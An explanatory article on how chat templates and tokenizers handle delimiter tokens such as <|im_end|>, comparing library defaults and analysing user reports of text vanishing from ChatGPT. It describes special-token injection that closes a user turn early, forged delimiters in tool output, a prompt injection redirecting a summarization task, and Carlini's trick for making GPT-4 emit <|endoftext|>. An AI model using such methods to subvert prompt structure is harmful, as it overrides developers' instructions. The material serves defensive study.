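# Delimiter Tokens in Chat Prompts and How Users Found Text That Chat Models Ignore

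## How a chat message becomes the tokens a model reads

A chat model is a language model trained to answer messages. A conversation with one appears on screen as separate messages, but the model processes it as a single sequence of tokens. A token is a unit of text, often a word or a piece of a word, represented by an integer id. A few of the tokens in the sequence are delimiter tokens, which mark where a message starts, who is speaking and where the message ends, and carry no content themselves. Developers also call them special tokens or control tokens.

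Delimiter tokens have a written form, such as `<|im_start|>`, that anyone can type into a chat window. Depending on the service, the software may delete the string, treat it as a real delimiter, reject the message, or pass the characters on as ordinary text. Users see only what they typed and what came back, and some have tried to work out from these which of the four happened. Their reasoning makes sense only if you know the path a message takes, so it helps to follow one message, the word `Hello`, from the text box to the reply.

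### From the text box to the chat template

When the user presses enter, the browser or app sends a server a list of messages that have not yet been combined into a prompt. Each message has content and a role, which is the source the software assigns to it. The list includes the conversation's earlier messages, because the model retains nothing between requests. It usually also includes a system message with the developer's instructions, which the user never sees. Hugging Face maintains the most common library for open models, and its guide *Chat templates* gives the usual roles as system, user and assistant. Meta's *Llama 3.1* page adds a fourth, `ipython`, for the output of tools. OpenAI's guide to its newer "harmony" format lists five roles in descending order of authority: system, developer, user, assistant and tool.

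Software can change a prompt before it reaches the model, commonly because the conversation is too long. Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)* describes a model, since retired, with a limit of 4,096 tokens for prompt and reply together, and the simplest remedy it offers is to drop the oldest messages. Safety filters also run at this stage. Microsoft's *Content risk mitigation strategies with Azure AI* describes classifiers that check both the prompt and the model's reply for harmful content, and a related Microsoft page explains that the filter works better when it can distinguish the system's text from the user's.

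The chat template, a small program, then joins the messages into one prompt. Lambert (2026) prints a typical template in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For each message, it writes a start delimiter, the role name, a line break, the content without surrounding white space, and an end delimiter. If user and assistant messages do not alternate, it stops with an error. Finally, it opens an assistant message and leaves it empty. Hugging Face warns that without this opening, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

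Lambert's template follows ChatML (Chat Markup Language), the format that OpenAI introduced for its ChatGPT models in March 2023. A system message and the user's `Hello` come out of it like this:

```
<|im_start|>system
Keep your answers short.<|im_end|>
<|im_start|>user
Hello<|im_end|>
<|im_start|>assistant
```

The same two messages in the format of Meta's Llama 3 models look like this:

```
<|begin_of_text|><|start_header_id|>system<|end_header_id|>

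Keep your answers short.<|eot_id|><|start_header_id|>user<|end_header_id|>

Hello<|eot_id|><|start_header_id|>assistant<|end_header_id|>

```

ChatML ends the role name with a line break, while Llama 3 encloses it between two dedicated delimiters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the models, explains that these header tokens give the source and destination of a message and that termination tokens such as `<|eot_id|>` (end of turn) mark when it is the other party's turn to speak. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* also treats line breaks as part of the format, and Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3* says that users must reproduce the layout exactly. ChatML has been used less consistently. Some of Microsoft's examples put a line break before `<|im_end|>` and others do not, so the model receives a different sequence in each case.

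Both formats are still in use. *Dropping the Anchor*, a July 2026 paper on handling long prompts, used one with a Llama 3.1 model and the other with a Qwen3 model. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models require the harmony format, which writes a message as `<|start|>{header}<|message|>{content}<|end|>`.

### From text to numbers

The tokenizer is the program that turns text into token ids and back, using a fixed vocabulary of pieces. A common word is often a single piece, and the tokenizer splits anything rarer into several pieces called subwords.

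Microsoft's guide has a worked example for the user's message and the opening of the reply. The string `<|im_start|>user`, a line break, `Hello<|im_end|><|im_start|>assistant` becomes seven ids:

`[100264, 882, 198, 9906, 100265, 100264, 78191]`

The first token is the start delimiter, 882 is the word `user`, 198 is the line break, and 9906 is the word `Hello`, the only one of the seven tokens that the user typed. The last three are the end delimiter, the start delimiter again, and `assistant`.

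Ids 100264 and 100265 are each reserved for one whole delimiter, however many characters it has. But the role names are ordinary vocabulary. Id 882 is the word `user`, and it marks a role only when it comes right after a start delimiter.

A tokenizer does not always convert a delimiter's text to its reserved id. For example, the token that opens every Llama 2 prompt is written as `<s>` and has the reserved id 1. But *Fine-Tuning Llama3 with Chat Data*, a tutorial for the machine-learning library PyTorch, passes `<s>` to the Llama 2 tokenizer as text and gets 529, 29879 and 29958, one id for each character. These ids represent ordinary subwords and have no special connection to id 1 for the model. The library and its settings determine whether a tokenizer produces the single reserved id or several ordinary ones.

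Next the ids become vectors, that is, lists of numbers. The model holds a table E with one row for every id in the vocabulary, and an id is simply a row number. For a prompt of n tokens t₁, …, tₙ, the model takes the rows E[t₁], …, E[tₙ] in order and computes from them a probability for every possible next token:

p(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, …, tₙ)

A reserved id has its own row, like any other id. The formula has no term for who wrote a token or how far to trust it, so the model's only information about who is speaking comes from the tokens and their order. *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection* (Willison, 2023) makes this point about instructions and user input, which end up in one list of integers whatever distinction the developer intended. This is partly because language models continued text before anyone used them for chat, and developers built chat by writing the conversation out as text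 for the model to continue.

To produce a reply, the software picks a next token from those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. It repeats this until the model generates a stop delimiter, which for a Llama 3 chat is `<|eot_id|>`. The generated tokens may include tool-protocol tokens, which mark a tool call or its output. Llama 3.1 opens a call to a built-in tool with `<|python_tag|>` and can end the message with `<|eom_id|>` to signal that it needs the tool's result before continuing. The tokenizer turns the ids back into text, a filter may check that text, and the service decides how much of it to show. *Chat Templates*, an article in the AI newsletter Asimov's Addendum, notes that the provider may strip out template elements before the reply reaches the user.

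### How delimiters get their meaning

The number 100264 has no inherent meaning, so the model has to learn from examples that it marks the start of a message. Lambert sets an exercise that shows this learning. The reader takes OLMo 2 1B, a small base model that has only learned to continue text, and trains it on conversations that a template has already put into a fixed layout. At first, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred training steps, it gives short answers to the same prompts and ends them properly with `<|endoftext|>`.

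Training of this kind usually scores the model only on the assistant's tokens. If A is the set of positions that the assistant's replies occupy, training reduces the sum

−Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁), for i in A.

This sum excludes the user's words and the delimiters around them, but they are part of the context for every prediction it includes. So the model learns what sort of text follows an assistant header and to end a reply where the replies in its training data ended.

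Chat models trained from the same base model can use different markers. Hugging Face compares two that started from Mistral-7B. Mistral's own version puts `[INST]` and `[/INST]` around the user's message, while Zephyr labels its speakers `<|user|>` and `<|assistant|>`. According to Hugging Face, both perform drastically worse if the markers are swapped. A delimiter can also be in a model's vocabulary before the model has been trained to use it. PyTorch's tutorial notes that most of Llama 3's special tokens are untrained in the base model, so it recommends a plainer prompt for that model. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), a study of tokens that rarely or never appeared in a model's training, reports that such tokens can lead to invented content or garbled output.

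A model trained on many user messages between user delimiters will usually treat the next text between them as a user's message. This is a learned tendency, and nothing in the program enforces it. How much the model relies on the delimiters, rather than the style of the text between them, is an empirical question.

### Markers that are only text

Prompt writers often invent their own markers, such as triple quotes around a document or a row of hash signs above the instructions. These markers become ordinary subword tokens, and no software treats them as structure. They may still help, since the model was trained on many kinds of text that use quotation marks and headings. But a user can type the same characters and produce the same tokens.

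Meta trained the Llama 2 chat model on the tags `[INST]` and `<<SYS>>`, so they carried meaning for the model even though they had no reserved ids. In PyTorch's tutorial, the tokenizer splits `[INST]` into 518, 25580 and 29962 (the opening bracket, the letters and the closing bracket) and `<<SYS>>` into four pieces. Training a model to heed a marker is therefore separate from giving the marker a reserved id. Most of the special tokens in the Llama 3 base model have reserved ids, but the model wasn't trained to heed them.

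The same written marker can be plain text in one tokenizer and a reserved token in another. The French developer Mistral AI used `[INST]` as plain text in its first tokenizer. In every later one, it gave the marker a reserved id and kept `[INST]` only as a way to write that id down. Mistral AI's *Control Tokens* cites efficiency, since one token replaces about three, and security. With the first tokenizer, a user could type `[INST]` in the middle of a message and break the template. Mistral AI argues that users can never insert the marker with the later tokenizers, because it exists only as an id with no corresponding string.

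That argument holds as long as the software encodes the user's text separately and adds the delimiter ids afterwards. It fails if the software builds one long string and then tokenizes it. OpenAI drew this distinction in its first description of ChatML. In the version it preferred, the prompt is a list in which delimiters and text are different types of object, so no typed text can turn into a delimiter. It called the single-string version "unsafe" and compared the danger to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Microsoft's seven-id example uses a single string, and its settings make the tokenizer convert any `<|im_end|>` in that string, including one the user typed. Microsoft advises developers to keep such strings out of user input.

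### Four things people mean by "ignored"

Users who test delimiter strings tend to report that the model "ignored" part of what they typed. This can mean at least four different things, which happen at different steps as the message is processed.

Software may have deleted the text before the model read it. Such removed text is lost before tokenization, when a preprocessing rule cuts out delimiter strings, the template trims white space, or the software drops the oldest messages from a long conversation. The text is absent from the prompt, so the model isn't ignoring it and can only guess if asked about the missing words.

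In the second case, the tokenizer parses the string as a control token. If a user types the ten characters `<|im_end|>`, for example, the model receives one reserved id. The string no longer counts as content, so it can look deleted to the user, but it may have a large effect on the prompt. Here it closes the user's message early, and whatever the user wrote after it is outside that message.

Text can also reach the model intact but fail to affect the reply as expected. This is disregarded text, and it arises inside the model, between the input vectors and the generated ids. In an example from Willison's post, he took a prompt from a course that OpenAI had helped produce, which asked for a summary of the text between triple backticks. With the course's sample text, the model wrote a summary. Willison then submitted text that imitated a finished summary and then asked for a poem about a panda.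 The model followed this later request and wrote the poem, although the instruction to summarize was still in the prompt.

Finally, the model may have read or written the text, but the service or web page didn't show it to the user. A browser, for example, can treat characters in angle brackets as page markup and display nothing. Services can also hide text on purpose. In OpenAI's harmony format, the model writes its reasoning to a channel named `analysis`, which OpenAI tells developers not to show to users, and its answer to a channel named `final`. OpenAI's guide also tells developers to drop the reasoning from the next prompt once the answer is complete, unless the model was calling tools along the way. If the user then asks about the dropped reasoning, the model can't see it either.

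## What the documentation and tokenizer libraries say should happen to delimiter text

A user who types `<|im_end|>` into a chat window can't see which tokens the model received. But much of the software that converts text to tokens is public, and its documentation and code show that its developers intended different things. By default, Hugging Face's tokenizers convert typed delimiters into delimiter tokens, while OpenAI's library stops with an error. The team behind Qwen, Alibaba's model family, has tried three different defaults on one tokenizer.

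### How typed characters become a reserved id

A tokenizer holds a list of registered delimiter strings, each with its reserved id. Before it splits anything into subwords, it searches the input for these strings and replaces each exact match with its reserved id. It runs the subword algorithm only on the remaining text, so it never splits a registered delimiter into several tokens, as Hugging Face's *Input sequences* explains.

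The search compares characters, regardless of who typed them. A string is a delimiter only because it is on the list. OpenAI's *tiktoken*, the introduction to the company's tokenizer library, shows how to add ChatML's two delimiters to the GPT-4 encoding with one line of code each. Without those lines, the tokenizer treats the same strings as plain text.

Qwen's *Tokenization*, a note on the Qwen-7B model, works through both outcomes for a line of Python that prints the end-of-document delimiter, `print("<|endoftext|>")`. If the tokenizer searches for delimiters, the line becomes four ids:

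`[1350, 445, 151643, 899]`

Here 151643 is the reserved id, and the other three stand for `print`, `("` and `")`. If the tokenizer doesn't search, the line becomes eight:

`[1350, 9639, 91, 8691, 723, 427, 91, 82598]`

These are the pieces `print`, `("<`, `|`, `endo`, `ft`, `ext`, `|` and `>")`. The delimiter's first and last characters have merged with the punctuation around them. When the tokenizer splits a delimiter, the resulting sequence of ids therefore depends on the neighbouring text.

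### Four policies for delimiter text

Software can handle a delimiter in a user's message in four ways. The table shows each one applied to Qwen's line of Python.

| Policy | What the model receives | What the user notices | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parse it as control | Four ids, one of them reserved | Perhaps nothing, perhaps a strange or truncated reply | The string stops being content, and the user's text can alter the structure of the prompt |
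| Split it into ordinary subwords | Eight ordinary ids that spell the whole line | Usually nothing, and the model can discuss the string | A few extra tokens |
| Reject the request | Nothing | An error message, if the service shows it | The whole request, including the harmless parts |
| Delete the string | The line `print("")` | A reply that seems to overlook part of the message | The string itself, usually without notice |

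Parsing delimiter text lets developers write a whole prompt as one string, including delimiters, and get the right token ids back. It becomes a problem when part of the string came from someone else, because the tokenizer also parses any delimiters in that part.

None of the tokenizer settings described below deletes delimiter text from input, so a service has to add a separate step to do this, as ChatGPT appears to. Some libraries can delete delimiters from output. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes a setting, `skip_special_tokens`, that leaves them out when the tokenizer turns ids back into text. Qwen's code does the same by keeping only ids below 151643, where its reserved ids start, straight after the 151,643 ordinary tokens counted in Qwen's *Key Concepts*. A model could therefore read a delimiter and reproduce it correctly, but the user would see a gap and couldn't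 tell whether the delimiter had been deleted from the input or the output.

### Hugging Face parses by default

Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, shows the choice on Microsoft's small Phi-3 model, whose replies begin with the marker `<|assistant|>`. With the default settings, the tokenizer turns these thirteen characters into one id:

`[32001]`

With the option `split_special_tokens=True`, it produces six:

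`[529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989, 29958]`

The first and last ids are the angle brackets, the repeated 29989 is the vertical bar, and the two ids in the middle spell `assistant`. Both lists decode to the same text, but only 32001 is the token that marked the start of assistant messages in training.

Hugging Face leaves the option off by default. Willison dates it to version 4.32.0 of the library, in August 2023. BOINC AI's *Tokenizer*, a copy of the documentation for version 4.34, describes it as working only with "slow" tokenizers, which are written in Python. Hugging Face's current definition omits that restriction.

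The splitting option is also easy to confuse with `add_special_tokens`. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Tokenizers* defines `add_special_tokens` as controlling whether the tokenizer adds delimiters of its own, such as a beginning-of-text token. It is on by default, and turning it off doesn't affect delimiters already in the text. Willison had learned of the splitting option from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* (August 2024) gives an example with Llama 3 that involves both settings. Karpathy encoded a string containing `<|end_of_text|>` with the defaults. The tokenizer put the beginning-of-text token, id 128000, in front and turned the typed `<|end_of_text|>` into its reserved id, 128001. Karpathy advised developers to turn off `add_special_tokens`, turn on splitting, and add the delimiters themselves in code.

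Both men also suggested a shortcut, Hugging Face's function `apply_chat_template`, which builds the prompt from a list of messages. Willison wanted confirmation that it handles typed delimiters correctly. It may not, at least when used in the simplest way, because the ChatML template that Keshwani quotes from Hugging Face's documentation uses plus signs to join the start delimiter, the role, the user's content and the end delimiter into one string. This single-string method lets the tokenizer treat typed delimiters as real ones. Turning on splitting doesn't fix this, because the tokenizer then also splits the template's own delimiters, and the model gets no real delimiters.

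Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that when a tool's output contains a typed delimiter, vLLM, a common program for serving models, passes the delimiter to the model as a reserved id. They also found that the splitting option misses tool-protocol tokens in 33 of the 67 tokenizer configurations they audited, because it applies only to tokens the configuration declares special.

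In contrast, the tokenizing function in llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, encodes delimiter text as regular text unless its parsing switch is turned on. A change to the code, *BERT tokenizer fixes*, renamed that switch from `special` to `parse_special` and named the setting for adding delimiters `add_special`, which makes the two harder to mix up. PyTorch's torchtune, a library for further training of models, also encodes delimiter text as regular text.

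### OpenAI's tiktoken rejects by default

The `encode` function in OpenAI's tokenizer library (*tiktoken / core.py*) has two settings for delimiter strings. `allowed_special` lists the strings to convert to reserved ids and is empty by default. `disallowed_special` lists the strings that cause an error and defaults to `"all"`, which means every registered delimiter not on the allowed list. The function checks for disallowed strings before it encodes the text. Any delimiter on neither list is encoded as ordinary subwords.

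Two settings are enough to select three of the four policies. These are the results for the text `<|endoftext|>` in GPT-2's encoding:

| Call | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `encode(text)` | Reject | `ValueError` |
| `encode(text, allowed_special="all")` | Parse | `[50256]` |
| `encode(text, disallowed_special=())` | Split | `[27, 91, 437, 1659, 5239, 91, 29]` |

OpenAI explains in a code comment that the default is strict because delimiter tokens can trick a model into doing something the developer doesn't want. The error message begins "Encountered text corresponding to disallowed special token", names the string, and lists ways to get rid of the error. The first is to put the string on the allowed list, which means parsing it as a delimiter. The next is to exempt the string from the check, which means splitting it into ordinary tokens. Of these two, only the second is safe for text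 from a user, but a developer in a hurry may well take the first. Karpathy recommends calling `encode_ordinary` instead, which never looks for delimiters.

Another function in the same file, `encode_to_numpy`, departs from this scheme. It takes the same two settings as `encode` and makes the same check, but then passes the full set of delimiters to the encoder, whatever the developer allowed. So `encode_to_numpy` parses a typed delimiter under `disallowed_special=()`, the setting that makes `encode` split it. A developer who had read the documentation carefully would still get this wrong, and would find out only by looking at the ids.

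Programs that never send delimiter text to a model can also reject it. LangChain's *from_tiktoken_encoder* describes a tool that splits long documents and uses tiktoken only to measure their length. The tool keeps `disallowed_special='all'`, so a document that mentions `<|endoftext|>` can stop the program during counting.

The people most likely to run into this are those who work on language models. krzysztop, in *Disallowed special token found*, a thread on the forum of the code-search company Sourcegraph, had a repository of code for learning about language models. Its files contained the delimiters of the model, as such files do, and Sourcegraph's assistant refused them with an error that named `<|im_start|>`. krzysztop asked how to mark the strings so that the assistant would accept the files as context. The answer was that users can't change this, because the refusal is a guardrail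 against prompt injection and works "by design". (Prompt injection means slipping instructions into text that a model is supposed to treat as material to work on.)

The tool failed on exactly the files the user wanted help with because delimiter strings belonged in those files, and nobody was attempting an attack. The error message at least included the string, so the user could see what caused the failure, which parsing or deletion would not have shown. Another reply in the thread proposed removing the delimiters from the context or replacing them with safe words, much as web pages encode angle brackets. Either change would get the request through, but the model would then be reading altered code. For someone learning how chat templates work, the altered part could be what they were asking about. Splitting would have given the model every character of the file while preventing the user's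 text from producing the reserved ids.

### Qwen tried three defaults

Qwen's tokenizer is built on tiktoken. Its published code shows that the team first split every typed delimiter into ordinary tokens, then rejected delimiters, and later parsed them as special tokens. The first version called `encode_ordinary` to avoid injection attacks, according to a note in the code.

Then yangapku replaced that call with `encode` in *update cpu support, readme and convert_tokens_to_string*, which adopted tiktoken's strict default. The new instructions included a warning that typing a delimiter such as `<|endoftext|>` would now cause an error, and an explanation of how to lift the restriction.

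The third version, in Qwen's *refactor tokenization and update readme*, parses every known delimiter, and the instructions state that injection attack prevention is now off. In its note on tokenization, the Qwen team still calls splitting the correct behaviour and the common practice of parsing unsafe. The team switched to parsing for compatibility, because splitting conflicted with what other developers' code expected and required those developers to write an extra step.

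In the same update, Qwen changed the written form of its spare tokens from `<extra_0>` to `<|extra_0|>`, so that ordinary text would be less likely to contain one by accident. More importantly, it kept the new default out of the function that builds its chat prompts. That function encodes each message's role and content with an empty allowed list, which splits any typed delimiter into subwords, and then puts the real delimiter ids around the result. The same typed delimiter could therefore reach the same model as a reserved id if a developer called the tokenizer directly, or as subwords if they used Qwen's chat function.

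### What OpenAI specified, from ChatML to harmony

OpenAI's own ChatML document is no longer where the company published it, but edwardzjl (2023), in *openai's chat markup language*, preserved a copy. In the list version that OpenAI preferred to a single string, a user's turn looks like this:

```
{"token": "<|im_start|>"},
"user\nHow are you",
{"token": "<|im_end|>"}
```

Anything the user types stays inside the quoted string, which also holds the role name.

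OpenAI did not follow this throughout the document. Its example of how to show the model sample answers is one raw string, with the placeholder `{{user input here}}` directly between the delimiters. OpenAI warns on the same page that this form "inherently allows injections".

Because ChatML shows the model where each piece of text came from, OpenAI saw it as an opportunity to "mitigate and eventually solve" injections. That depends on the model giving the developer's text more weight than the user's. OpenAI acknowledged in the same document that the models of the time had been trained on only a few system messages and gave much more weight to user examples.

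Most developers never handled ChatML directly. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs*, they sent messages as structured data, which OpenAI's servers converted to ChatML. According to the ChatML document, developers could expect direct access to the format later. The structured request keeps content and role separate on the way to the server, but the announcement doesn't cover how the server encodes the content.

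By 2024, OpenAI was using different delimiters in its examples. In the May 2024 Model Spec, its guidelines for how models should behave, OpenAI (2024) shows a message that calls a Python tool:

`<|start|>assistant<|recipient|>python<|content|>import this<|end_turn|>`

OpenAI wrote only that a message "might appear as" this, so the line can't count as documentation of what any particular model received.

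OpenAI is more firmly committed to the harmony format, because it released the models that use it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) dates the models to 5 August 2025. OpenAI's guide to the format assigns reserved ids to seven delimiters, including 200006 for `<|start|>`, 200007 for `<|end|>` and 200008 for `<|message|>`. But role names are ordinary vocabulary, and in the guide's sample of model output, the word `assistant` after a start token has the id 173781.

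OpenAI recommends building prompts with its renderer library, which takes message objects and returns token ids. This implements the design preferred in 2023, since the developer doesn't have to assemble a raw string. For developers who write their own renderer, the guide shows the format as text. Its sections on special tokens and message layout give no rule for message content that contains the characters `<|end|>`. A developer who follows them by joining strings and then parsing the result reintroduces the problem that OpenAI described in 2023.

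In Harmony, the model ends its answer with `<|return|>`, which signals the software to stop generating. Harmony also requires the software to replace `<|return|>` with `<|end|>` when it stores that answer for the next turn. So even in a correctly built system, the delimiters a model reads in the history can differ from the ones it wrote.

### How far the comparison with SQL injection holds

Karpathy called parsing delimiters that users type "equivalent to SQL injection attacks". He argued that functions that convert text to tokens should never look for delimiters in a string, and that only separate code should add them. He guessed that around half of existing code had such bugs.

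OpenAI had already made the comparison to SQL injection in the ChatML document, and Willison traces the term "prompt injection" to a tweet of 13 May 2022 about whether services built on GPT-3 were open to an equivalent attack. The comparison is much stronger for the reserved ids Karpathy was writing about than for the plain-word instructions discussed in the tweet.

In a typical SQL injection, a quotation mark in the visitor's text ends a value early, and the database runs what follows as part of the command. A typed `<|im_end|>` closes the user's message early for the same reason: the program mixed data with control characters and then parsed the mixture. The main remedy in both cases is to handle the two separately. Database programmers send the command and the values separately, and Qwen's chat function encodes content and delimiters separately. Crude filtering also blocks legitimate text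 in both cases. A website that refuses every apostrophe rejects the name O'Brien, and Sourcegraph's assistant rejected a repository about language models.

Ding (2025) gives the same diagnosis in *Token Injection Crashing LLM Inference With Special Tokens*, a talk at the Black Hat Europe security conference, and demonstrates that delimiter text in an ordinary request could crash the software running a model. In these cases, conventional code acts on the reserved ids by fixed rules, as a database does, regardless of how the model would have interpreted them.

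The comparison with a forged database command is weaker once the tokens reach the model. The database language defines what the command does, but Karpathy describes the result of a forged delimiter as undefined, because it gives the model a sequence unlike its training data. The model may start a new turn, produce nonsense or respond as if the delimiter weren't there.

The remedy is also weaker, which matters more. A database that receives a value separately will never run it as a command. But a model that receives a delimiter as ordinary subwords still reads them in the same sequence as everything else, along with any instruction that follows. Zhan and colleagues tested this with forged delimiters in tool output. Splitting the delimiters into subwords cut the attacks' success by 39 to 66 percentage points on three of four model families, but by only about 8 on the fourth, Qwen3-8B, which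 could still recognise the forged turn from its text. Karpathy's advice therefore fixes a real bug in the software around the model, but it can't guarantee, as the database remedy does, that inserted text will never act as a command.

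## User reports of text that disappeared from chat services

OpenAI publishes its tokenizer library, but not the code that prepares a ChatGPT message for the model. Users who noticed that ChatGPT had missed part of a message therefore had to infer the cause from the message on their screen, the reply, and what changed when they altered the text. Three reports of missing text, from around 2023, concern ChatGPT and GPT-4. Together they are good evidence that ChatGPT's software deleted delimiter text, although OpenAI doesn't seem to have confirmed this.

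### A made-up word in delimiter brackets

The most useful report is a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Special characters causing text loss issues*. Its author had noticed that GPT-4 couldn't see text between the symbols `<|` and `|>`, and gave this prompt as an example:

`Please repeat the following text: <|blocked|>`

A user asked GPT-4 to repeat a word in brackets. GPT-4 offered to repeat the text, but replied that "you haven't provided any specific text for me to repeat". This is an echo test, in which a user asks the model to repeat a string to learn whether the string reached it. The user got the same result with other words between the brackets, unless they added spaces or punctuation marks. They also ran the text through OpenAI's tiktoken library and found nothing wrong with the tokens. They later reported that when they refreshed the page, the brackets and the word had also disappeared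 from their own message.

The author suspected that either a cleaning step applied a regular expression (a pattern for matching text) before the input reached the model, or OpenAI used the brackets for a hidden internal purpose. One person replied that ChatGPT did this on purpose, to keep a user's text from triggering tiktoken's `ValueError` or turning into the special tokens that enclose messages. They added that ChatGPT used more delimiters than OpenAI had made public, and that developers were unlikely to see such losses in real applications. The author thanked them and asked nothing further. Nothing in the reply shows that its writer worked for OpenAI, so it is best read as an informed guess.

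### The end-of-text string

Another ChatGPT user saw the same thing with a real delimiter, the end-of-document marker `<|endoftext|>`. When the user sent the string by itself, ChatGPT replied that the prompt was empty. The user then put it in a sentence about the token and asked ChatGPT to correct the sentence. The string was visible in the message at first but later vanished, as the first string had after a window switch or page refresh. OpenAI's public tokenizer page split the string into seven ordinary tokens, which did not explain why ChatGPT lost it.

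This user had also found Reddit posts from two months earlier, when the string did not vanish but produced strange replies. Someone else who tried an end-of-text prompt got a synopsis of the television series *Dark*, an answer about fish tongues, and code for averaging a list of numbers. ChatGPT's handling of the string may therefore have changed within those two months.

*Little Bobby ‹|endoftext|›* (Carlini, 2023) describes a case in which the model itself wrote ‹|endoftext|›. In July 2023 Carlini, a computer-security researcher, was using GPT-4 to write code and asked it about GPT-2's tokenizer. Partway through, the reply changed subject to obesity.

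According to Carlini, typing `<|endoftext|>` in his own message had no effect because the model "just ignores it and pretends it's not there". He got the model to produce the string by typing it with extra spaces and asking for it back without them. Spaces had also let the string through in the forum thread. After writing the token, the model treated the current document as finished and started another.

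Carlini could only speculate about the cause. He supposed that the base model used `<|endoftext|>` to mark the boundary between documents, while chat training used a different token to mark the end of the conversation. If the software running the model checked only for the second token, it would keep generating text after the first. The model would then continue as if starting a new document, which could be on any subject.

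Carlini also sketched how someone might exploit this in a chatbot whose prompt includes other people's data. He compared it to a null-string injection, in which a stray zero byte makes a program treat a piece of text as finished. He reported the bug to OpenAI on 18 July. OpenAI replied that it wasn't worried about anyone exploiting the bug, and Carlini called it fun but "not really an exploit".

*ChatGPT struggles to express the end of text token*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, describes a different failure in the model's output. While explaining what special tokens are for, ChatGPT wrote `<|startoftext|>` but stopped after the opening quotation mark of its next example. The user who started the thread thought the missing text was `<|endoftext|>`. If so, the software stopped at the token, whereas Carlini supposed that the version he used did not. There was probably no rule deleting everything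 in these brackets from ChatGPT's output, since `<|startoftext|>` appeared intact.

### Deletion, parsing or a glitch token

Besides deletion and parsing, users proposed a third explanation, that the text reaches the model but the model can't interpret it. This happens with glitch tokens, which rarely appeared in the model's training data.

Researchers found glitch tokens in early 2023 while examining the vocabulary that GPT-2 and GPT-3 share. When they asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat ` SolidGoldMagikarp`, a Reddit username, it returned "distribute". It replied to other odd-looking tokens with insults or claims that it hadn't heard. The likely reason is that the text used to build the tokenizer contained these strings often enough to give them their own ids, while the text used to train the model contained few or none of them. The vectors representing these tokens would therefore have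 been more or less arbitrary.

Some glitch tokens looked just like deleted text. When a user asked ChatGPT what `龍喚士` was, it replied that the question didn't contain enough information. The user then asked it to repeat the question, and it wrote "What is?". Asking a model to repeat a prompt therefore can't by itself show whether text was removed or ignored.

Glitch tokens also still existed at the time of these reports. OpenAI seems to have changed ChatGPT in February 2023 so that most of the known ones stopped causing trouble, but in June GPT-4 was still misreading ` davidjl`, another username, as "jdl" or "JD". When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", a version of GPT-5 from August 2025 replied with a Malayalam word for "people".

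The three explanations lead to different expectations, and users could check some of these from outside.

| Explanation | Strings affected | User's message after a reload | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software deletes a pattern | Any string of the right shape | String gone, if the service stores the cleaned message | As if the user had never typed the string |
| Tokenizer parses a delimiter | Only registered delimiters | Normally unchanged | Possibly strange or cut short |
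| Model can't read a glitch token | Only particular, poorly trained tokens | Unchanged | A wrong word, an evasion or a gap |

The made-up word `<|blocked|>` is the best evidence for deletion. Parsing could explain the forum thread only if OpenAI had registered that word and every other one the author tried. Glitch tokens don't explain the thread well either, because a glitch token is a particular vocabulary entry, and tiktoken splits `<|blocked|>` into ordinary tokens. If the model couldn't read those tokens, users would have noticed missing words and vertical bars in many messages unrelated to delimiters.

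One short regular expression would account for all the strings. In most programming languages, `<\|\w+\|>` matches the opening bracket, then any run of letters, digits and underscores, then the closing bracket. It matches `<|blocked|>`, `<|endoftext|>` and `<|im_start|>`, but not a version with a space or an exclamation mark inside. This is only an illustration, since nobody outside OpenAI has seen the rule, if there was one. Unlike a list, a general pattern would cover delimiters that OpenAI added later, and it would prevent users from discovering unpublished delimiters by testing which strings disappeared.

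The exception for spaces is weak evidence for any one of the three explanations, because all of them predict it. Spaces would stop a pattern from matching or a tokenizer from recognising a registered delimiter, and they can split a glitch token into harmless pieces.

The text's disappearance after a page reload is more informative. Before a reload, the browser can keep showing the text as the user typed it, but afterward it has to fetch the conversation from OpenAI's servers. The string was missing after the reload, which suggests that something had removed it from the stored message. A tokenizer normally works on a copy of the text and doesn't change the stored message, and a fault inside the model couldn't change it either.

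`<|endoftext|>` could also have vanished on a reload because it was parsed as a delimiter, if the service stored messages as token ids and left out special tokens when turning them back into text, as Hugging Face's `skip_special_tokens` setting does. But that can't explain why `<|blocked|>` vanished, since it shouldn't have had a reserved id. The reload and the made-up word are therefore much stronger evidence together than either is alone.

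A display fault could also hide text in angle brackets. That would explain what happened on reload, but not GPT-4's reply, because what the browser shows doesn't affect what the model has already received. A second, unrelated fault would have to have affected the same strings to explain the reply.

Carlini's bug is a further argument against the glitch-token explanation, at least for `<|endoftext|>`. This token was common in training because it came at the end of document after document, and a model that had learned its meaning thoroughly would be expected to change the subject abruptly after it, as this one did. His statement that the model ignored the token in his input is less helpful, because he couldn't see whether the token had reached the model or been deleted first.

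### What the earlier strange replies could mean

The Reddit posts are harder to interpret. The obvious reading is that ChatGPT at first parsed a typed `<|endoftext|>` as a control token, which made the model start on an unrelated subject, and that OpenAI then began deleting the string. This reading fits the order of events and Carlini's demonstration that the token could have such an effect.

But an empty message could have produced the same replies. *I Think I Found a Privacy Exploit in ChatGPT* (tane.dev, 2023) describes a programming mistake that sent empty prompts to OpenAI's API, the interface that lets developers' programs use its models. Every prompt got a reply on a seemingly random subject. One gave an opinion on whether South Korea should ban tattoos, another gave reassurance that attraction to fictional characters is common, and a third listed the ten most-used emojis.

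The author suspected that many of these were replies meant for other users, but conceded that the model might have invented them. Invention seems to me much the simpler explanation. The replies read like answers to questions nobody asked, and a chat template still puts a user header before an empty message and an assistant header after it. A model trained to answer whatever comes between those headers may well produce a plausible answer to some likely question.

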